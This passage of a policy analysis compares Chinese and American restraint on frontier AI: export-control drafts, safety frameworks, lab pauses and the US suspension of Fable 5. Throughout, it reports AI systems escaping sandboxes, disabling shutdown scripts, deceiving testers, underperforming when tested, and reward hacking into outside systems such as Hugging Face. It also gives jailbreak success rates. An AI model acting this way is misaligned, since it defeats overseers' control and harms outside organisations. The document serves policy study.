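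Even if the draft becomes law unchanged, it will have little effect on K3. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights in July, and if it did, they are already public. The rule would apply to whatever Moonshot has kept private, such as its training code, and to later models.

### Weaker hacking skills and missing weights

Chinese labs began to release their models more cautiously in the month after the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba also made their recent models better at defending against attacks. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so nobody outside the company can download and modify the full version.

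The draft may not explain all this, because it's unclear whether its ban on AI that can attack critical infrastructure would cover general models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is specially or mainly intended for sensitive uses, and a model like Hy4 is meant for almost anything. If the ban did cover general models, a lab that released one with weak hacking skills would have less reason to fear that officials would apply the ban to it.

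The labs also had their own reasons for limits. K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not then attack other companies' websites. In October CrowdStrike's researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months. A lab that wants foreign business customers would lose some if criminals were known to favour its models.

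The dates don't show whether the labs acted independently or in response to the draft. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model's weights in August, two months before the draft. That looks like independent judgement, although MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so some labs may have known by August what officials were worried about. Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after the draft. It could have retrained a finished model to refuse hacking tasks in that time, but it would have had to decide much earlier to leave hacking material out of the initial training.

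Alibaba's decision is the hardest to attribute to the draft, since publishing weights would get an automatic licence. The company had already kept some of its best models closed, and its commercial interest is enough to explain the decision, because it makes money when customers have to use its cloud to reach those models. It may also doubt that licences will stay automatic, or have wanted to please the officials who had just proposed the controls. For Tencent and Moonshot, the draft probably reinforced a change the labs were already considering, though independent tests have not established the size or cause of the reduction.

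These changes restrain what the labs release more than what they build. The draft would not stop Tencent from keeping a version of Hy4 with its full hacking skills for its own staff. But a lab that left attack techniques out of its training data would weaken its own copy too, restraining development in one narrow field. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving such material out makes open-weight models harder to misuse but can't eliminate the risk.

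### Training continues at home

The draft is a case of release restraint. It would control what crosses the border, so a lab could train a model ten times larger than K3 in Beijing without telling MOFCOM. The 10^26 threshold came from American policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies planning a training run above that size to report it to the government and share their safety test results. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses the number. The MOFCOM draft applies the threshold only when a company exports the model's core technology.

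MOFCOM also seems to have tried to avoid hindering training. Companies could get automatic licences to build their own data centres abroad, have chips manufactured in foreign factories, or do joint research with foreign resources. These exceptions matter to labs that are short of chips, including those that already train models in South-East Asia.

The Straits Times still expects the restrictions to hamper development, because labs are training ever larger models that they might struggle to send abroad. Any slowdown would probably come from lost income. A foreign company that insists on running a private copy might choose another supplier if a licence takes months. But Moonshot could still sell access to the same model over the internet, and most foreign individuals and small companies would never need a private copy. The lost income would slow a lab only if it depended heavily on large foreign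 customers.

The draft could also speed up releases. ChinaTalk argues that labs have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. A lab that did this would have less time to test for dangerous abilities, and it could not take the weights back if it found one later. The incentive is weakened because a lab that waited could probably get an automatic licence. It would be strongest for a lab that expects officials to break their promise. Alibaba has so far withheld its weights instead.

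### Guarding technology or preventing misuse?

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the AI controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The spokesperson gave the example of malicious code that hostile groups could obtain and use to attack infrastructure or government systems. The bans on attack software and on agents for sensitive settings fit this explanation. A government can also reasonably worry about hacking tools when its own networks are a possible target.

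Most of the other AI entries are easier to explain as protection for valuable technology. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that designs for advanced chips, clusters of 10,000 processors and software for combining chips from different makers have nothing to do with misuse. Combining chips is valuable to China because it lets labs train on Nvidia and Huawei processors together and so partly get around American controls. The article argues that the order lets Beijing monitor, slow or stop the flow of Chinese AI technology abroad whenever it chooses, even if it approves almost everything at first.

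Chinese commentators often say something similar. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) talk about preventing the outflow of core technologies. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (roughly, "Whom do China's tougher export rules target?"), says that China used to fear being cut off by others but now has leverage of its own. It argues that since the United States controls chips, China should control the fields in which it leads.

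Washington has used similar controls on AI models. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so US officials had to restrict use to keep foreigners away from the models. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, which gives Beijing a reason to focus on weights and code.

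Officials may not see the two purposes as separate, since the same ability can make a model both valuable and dangerous in the wrong hands. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hackers in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees Chinese models' hacking abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

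The automatic licence for published weights is the best evidence that preventing misuse is not the main purpose. A criminal can download a strong open model to attack a hospital, and the draft would make it easy for labs to publish such models. The exception is much like what a trade ministry would write if it wanted to win foreign users for Chinese models while keeping control of the most valuable deals. The bans on attack software suggest that concern about misuse is real but covers a small part of the list.

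MOFCOM's first licensing decisions would be better evidence of the rule's purpose than its statements. If officials delayed an open-weight release because tests showed the model was too good at hacking, they would be using the rule for safety. If they refused licences mainly to buyers from rival countries, or during a trade dispute with Washington, they would be using it to protect an advantage.

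## Do Beijing and the Chinese labs treat loss of control as a reason to slow down?

MOFCOM's promise to keep AI under human control was one of many similar statements from Chinese officials in 2026. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July, and in September a national safety framework described models that refuse to shut down. These statements affect the pace of AI only if labs act on them, for example by testing unfinished models for dangerous abilities, holding a model back or stopping a training run. Chinese labs do some testing, but there is very little sign that fear of losing control has made any of them delay their work.

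### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, the committee that drafted the chatbot tests, gives the fullest official account of the danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project, the committee wanted to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. The framework divided the risks into flaws in the technology, harms from its use and indirect effects on society. It treated an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control as an extreme case of the indirect effects. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, compares this version to a declaration of goals and principles.

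Version 2.0, released in 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary that China Daily quotes. The Carnegie Endowment found that Version 2.0 also discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here, "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, which a government can fear without believing that an AI system might escape.

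TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This time the concern does include AI that escapes control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

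The drafters then describe models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. They cite industry reports of a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, and of models that deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested. They also mention models that broke out of isolation and into real external systems to improve their test scores. The last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Chinese state media covered widely.

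Much of the new material concerns agents. OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (roughly, "China's chilling AI risk warning") compares the annex on agents to personnel management. Under the annex, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its riskiest actions. When an agent is no longer in use, the organisation should cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. These steps would help a company stop a deployed agent that misbehaved, but would help less with a new model whose abilities nobody had measured.

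TC260's framework also sorts AI risks into five grades, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Regulators could one day forbid labs to train top-grade systems without permission, but the framework is guidance, so a lab that ignored it would not break any law.

TC260 does not present any of this as a reason to slow down. It calls the innovation and development of AI the "first priority" in the same paragraph where it promises to study shared rules for catastrophic risks. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because a country that loses its supply of chips and software can't run its AI reliably. Officials could reduce that risk by speeding up work on domestic chips. American advocates of pacing want to slow the same kind of work, so both sides can say they are concerned about AI safety while wanting opposite policies.

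### Which dangers worry officials most?

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers still put political and social dangers first, but he sees "limited signs" that they have started to take two larger threats seriously.

The first is hacking. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Chinese officials soon saw what its hacking skill meant for national security. A US security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

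Chen warned about foreign models in hostile hands. That gives Beijing good reason to strengthen its networks, and perhaps to want equally strong models of its own, but little reason to ask Chinese labs to wait.

The second threat is runaway AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test them, and attack real systems. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had already issued a policy on agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

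Beijing seems to have changed its mind quickly about loss of control. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, summarises a report that a major state-affiliated think tank published in late 2025. The think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could bring a risk of loss of control, but gave that risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But the benchmark that another of the ministry's research centres began planning in July includes neither, so the ministry's institutes have not agreed on what a safety test should cover.

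Chan thinks the remaining difference with Washington is mostly about timing. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but he says they expect takeoff to be far off because they have fewer chips and progress more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree. A government that expects the danger in ten years can sincerely warn about it and still tell its labs to hurry now. The preface to the 2026 framework suggests that some officials no longer think the danger is so distant, though it calls for vigilance without giving a date.

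### Beijing's answer to Dario Amodei

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, two days before TC260 released version 3.0. He thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how much the US can slow down, so he asked Washington to widen that lead by tightening chip controls on China and cracking down on distillation.

The foreign ministry and state media reacted harshly. On 14 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Global Times. The newspaper called the essay a "Cold War script". Global Times and China Daily both argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to write global rules without China. They also said American companies smear China to justify export controls, heavy spending and rules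 that keep out smaller American competitors.

The day after the ministry attacked the call to slow down, Guo accepted part of the reasoning behind it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that, because AI is developing so fast, countries must "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

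In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang attribute the hostility to what Amodei wrote about China. They argue that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the party will always respond to the attack. In June and July, they note, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for a deliberate slowdown or said that safety might require one. Chinese media reported some of this, but the government said nothing.

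The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Amodei's essay attracted far more attention than the earlier statements, and it appeared shortly before Xi's Washington summit with Donald Trump. The foreign ministry might have answered any prominent American proposal that month, even a politer one.

### Why Chinese experts doubt the proposal

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy advisers. The sceptics mostly doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown would never work in practice. Few defended racing ahead as good in itself. Much of the coverage in the technology and business press just reported what each American executive had said.

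Their doubts about motives are easy to understand, because American labs lead and a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would help them stay ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts also ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI. They think a government that was truly afraid would regulate its own companies first.

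ChinaTalk says some Chinese researchers increasingly see American talk of AI safety as a form of containment. Its *10 Takeaways from Q3* describes a widely shared essay by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who argues that frontier AI should be broadly available rather than controlled by companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. These views could matter more than an editorial in a state newspaper, because a voluntary slowdown would need people like Liu to take part. They may also explain part of the appeal of open weights, since a researcher who believes American labs want a monopoly will see publishing a model as a public service.

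Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential people in China's AI policy community have told them privately of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as a response. Readers can't check these conversations, and people who talk to American researchers may be more sympathetic than their colleagues. Still, Sheehan has surveyed such advisers before and found their views changing, for example on jobs. He and Zhuang say the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

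An adviser who distrusts American motives might change his mind if American labs accepted binding limits at home. One who thinks a slowdown can't be verified would instead need something like a reliable way to count the chips in a training run. One who believes the take-off is far away, as Chan says Chinese companies do, would see no reason to slow down. American critics of pacing raise several of the same objections. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

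### The party journal and the Hong Kong forum

The subject has also reached publications that party officials read. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, carried an article on an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in ability that could follow once AI systems start building better ones. The journal belongs to the party's Central Committee, but its articles are not orders to labs, and their authority varies greatly. Officials read a speech by Xi or an article by a ministry's leadership as policy. A scholar's essay shows them that the editors consider the subject acceptable and important enough to study.

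Two months earlier, before the Washington summit, an article from the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, discussed AI as a national security risk. *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought*, by Alex Colville, who follows Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, treats the article as a guide to how the party's ideologues would define such risks. Officials who have read about catastrophic risks may recognise a dangerous incident sooner, and they tend to act early on dangers they recognise.

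The disagreement among senior scientists became public in December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, relying on the South China Morning Post's account, reports that speakers rejected calls from Amodei and Altman to slow frontier AI. By then Amodei had written another essay proposing a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

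Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over a single worry, but he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. If officials took that exception seriously, it would restrain development of the kind of system that Amodei fears most.

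Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Aviation regulators don't let an airline carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe, but Gong did not propose an equivalent test for AI models before labs use them internally.

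Xue Lan, who moderated the session and leads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a problem for Gao's exception, because if a lab can't predict that its next model will be able to rewrite its goals, a rule against such models will take effect only after the lab has built one. To avoid that, officials would have to make labs test models at intervals during training and stop if the results looked bad.

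None of the three panellists called for Chinese labs to slow down now. According to the newspaper, they agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how much warning a lab would get.

### What the labs have promised and disclosed

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulated attack and be more open about what the models could do. These promises resemble those that Western companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set, but the Chinese commitments include no such promise.

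Two months later, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an AI summit in France. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covers both the commitments and the launch. The state-backed association brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University and CAICT, and is China's nearest equivalent to the British and American safety institutes. It mainly gives foreign safety institutes someone to talk to. It is not a regulator and can't require Moonshot to hand over an unfinished model.

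Western labs publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the abilities a company would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. In 2025 METR, an American group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such a framework, none of them Chinese. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish one but missed the February 2025 deadline. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, but it does not bind the commercial labs. Chinese labs have paid more attention to safety since METR's count. ByteDance, for instance, has set up a new safety department, according to an October headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

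Labs can test for dangerous abilities without publishing the results, so outsiders may underestimate how much testing they do. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, says that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. He looked instead at the technical papers they publish with their models, which describe agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed and in some cases crashed the company's own systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged an outsider's systems.

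Either no agent has broken out at a Chinese lab or the labs have not told the public. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, but not to publish them. American federal law has no general duty to publish them either. Chinese readers learned a good deal about American agents when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own break-outs, but they would have no guarantee of learning about one in China. Even a lab that wants to be open may find it difficult. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it from its website and said that future findings would go through state databases.

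Chinese researchers understand reward hacking, the mechanism behind the American incidents. A model that reward hacks finds an unintended way to score well on a task instead of doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI named this as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", which implies that no single fix can remove it. A lab that believed this could decide to train more slowly until it had better safeguards. The Qwen team has instead kept looking for better ways to reward its coding agents, and three months after its statement Alibaba announced plans for much larger models.

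Some reports of runaway Chinese models look less alarming on closer inspection. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, researchers noticed Qwen models contacting Alibaba's servers without permission, but follow-up work suggests this was probably an accident.

Concordia AI runs its own tests of leading models from several countries, including China. Its May 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its measures of risk had risen several-fold and that a number of models had crossed a key threshold. A developer that treated loss of control as a reason to wait would probably have made more progress on preventing it, though Concordia's findings cover foreign labs as well as Chinese ones.

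### What British and American testers found

Government testers abroad have found Chinese models easy to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. A few months' lag in ability can't explain a gap that wide, which suggests that DeepSeek had put much less effort into safeguards.

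Later tests, including CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2, show only partial improvement. The UK institute found that a user could get around DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking just by asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. It also found that Kimi K3 could break out of a test environment.

Moonshot published K3's weights even though joint British and American results had already shown publicly that the model's safeguards were weak. JPMorgan analysts, whom Global Times quotes with approval, list K3 among the summer's open-weight models that anyone could download for free.

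Moonshot could reasonably have argued that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. By November it was more careful and removed dangerous hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. But Colville reports that the new model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. If that result holds up, general skill at coding and reasoning can make up for much of the removed material, and a lab that wanted a model to be weak at hacking might have to make it less capable overall.

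### Talks with Washington after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the summit's value in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue, not in any immediate breakthrough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the result might be "a channel rather than a process", meaning that officials could talk without any agency having to follow up.

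After the Washington summit in September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for reporting AI incidents to each other. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had a chance to meet that month at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but they did not appear to hold a follow-up on AI, according to Free Press Journal. In December, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the mechanism as unclear.

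Before a summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. The silence after Shenzhen fits his prediction, but it doesn't show which government let the matter drop. Export controls also have a drawback, because Chinese critics cite them as proof that American concern about safety is insincere.

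Chan proposes a more modest first step than a slowdown. He wants each government to learn how the other sees the risks and then look for overlap. Neither wants terrorists to design a virus with AI or its own AI agents to break into its companies by accident.

The incident mechanism can work only if the two sides first agree on what counts as an incident. Gong Ke told the Hong Kong forum that they should align their definitions and decide which accidents each must report. An agent that breaks into a foreign company would probably count, but a model that hides its abilities during a lab's own test might not, even though reporting it would give an earlier warning. Beijing should learn about serious break-ins under its 2025 rules and could tell Washington. But Chinese companies don't have to tell the public, so Washington would find it hard to know when Beijing had withheld something.

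### Does any rule bind development yet?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule required a lab to stop, delay or report a training run because the model might escape human control. Officials have written about this danger in several kinds of documents, some of which have legal force.

| Measure | What it covers | Effect on training a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting rules, 2025 | Serious cybersecurity incidents | Reports come after the event |
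| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | New clause on AI development and safety | No new legal requirements |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Asks for safeguards and does not limit ability |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improvement, deception, refusal to shut down | Guidance only |
| Draft export rules, October 2026 | Ban on exporting AI that is good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself | A lab could still build it in China |
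| Agent safety standard | Safety of AI agents | Still in draft |

The assessment of the Cybersecurity Law comes from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, which also describes new guidelines on AI emergencies. The guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

The draft export rules are the most revealing of these measures. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities that would put a system under the ban. Officials have therefore proposed a ban based partly on two abilities central to the fear of runaway AI, but it would cover only exports. If loss of control were the main concern, where a system runs would matter much less, since an AI that escaped from a server in Hangzhou could reach the rest of the world through the internet.

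The existing pre-release tests could become a real restraint sooner than a new law could. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. He thinks that if the party came to see AI-enabled hacking as a threat on the scale of forbidden content, regulators would already have the means to deal with it. The tests would still not cover a model that a lab kept for its own use.

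The agent safety standard could go further, because it would be mandatory, unlike the standard for chatbots. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Outlook India that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect on development will depend on whether it covers agents that a lab uses only to write code and run experiments for its next model. Officials faced a similar choice about scope in July 2023 and exempted work inside labs.

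## Are Chinese firms easier to restrain than American ones?

Neither American law nor Chinese rules clearly let officials stop a dangerous training run. People who expect Chinese firms to be easier to restrain usually mean that Chinese officials don't need such a rule. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* (2023) describes the Chinese government as "free from the burden of compromise" and so able to regulate AI more swiftly and secretly than Washington. But in June 2026 American officials cut off users' access to a frontier model within hours because they feared its hacking ability, and there is no known case of Beijing doing the same.

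| Point | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to stop a model | Officials can refuse or suspend a public service, but no rule covers training | Officials can use export law, on a disputed reading, to cut off foreign users, but no rule covers training |
| Speed | Days, through a summons | Hours in June 2026, but often years for a new federal law |
| Courts and lobbying | Firms lobby quietly and rarely challenge a central regulator | Firms sue, lobby openly and pay for election campaigns |
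| What officials can see inside a lab | Officials can enter and question staff, but labs need not report dangerous abilities | Labs let federal testers in by choice, and California requires some reports |
| Willingness to act | High over politics, data and foreign sales, untested over dangerous abilities | One forced withdrawal, but little interest in a general slowdown |
| Firms' restraint on themselves | Weaker hacking skills in some releases, no announced pause in training | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 |

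China's clearest advantage in restraining its firms is that a lab that receives an order has almost nobody to appeal to (third row). On the other points the two countries are closer than most accounts suggest, and American firms have the better record on self-restraint.

### How Washington switched off Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two related models it had recently released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

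The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use of the law unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told a House committee in July that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally review export licences, didn't have to approve this letter (S&P Global, 2026).

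The legal basis for Commerce's restriction was weak. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that using a chatbot probably isn't a release, since the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But engineers can sometimes recover source code from a program's machine-readable form, and export rules still don't treat giving that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, to justify restricting foreigners of every nationality.

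The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could also find them. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. The defence secretary, who had already cut Anthropic off from Pentagon work, celebrated the order. Officials may therefore have acted out of concern for safety, hostility to one company, or both.

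The order lasted 18 days. Commerce first let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

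Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. The right to go to court therefore gave an American lab little protection when it mattered. In a warning that would be familiar to a Chinese founder, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models with the government before release.

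But Anthropic published its objections within hours, Bloomberg printed the letter four days later, and members of Congress questioned Kessler in public. Chinese officials don't face questioning like this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials now make major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export office's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

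The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as a chip with a serial number. Fable is a partial exception because Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls and could therefore switch the model off everywhere. If Anthropic had published the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, the letter would have achieved very little.

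### Voluntary promises and state laws

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Under the order, officials are to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

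The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. The Fable letter supports this view, because a lab that refuses to cooperate now has reason to fear a similar letter. But a company applying for a licence normally knows what it has to prove, and in September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules.

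On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI lab) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

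When the companies met officials again on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and they would restrain development if the companies applied them to unreleased models. The government can't fine a company that misses the dates.

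The labs had already restrained themselves more than the accord asks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Axios reported on the two-week pause in August. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August. In September another agent got past a network filter during training. OpenAI then said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and the Associated Press reported that work would resume only once the company was confident in new safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the October release of its next model. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused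 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are the clearest cases of development restraint in either country. No official ordered them or could have stopped the companies from ending them early. Both labs paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pauses don't show that a lab would pause before an accident. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported at the time.

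State laws bind American AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. No Chinese rule requires anything similar.

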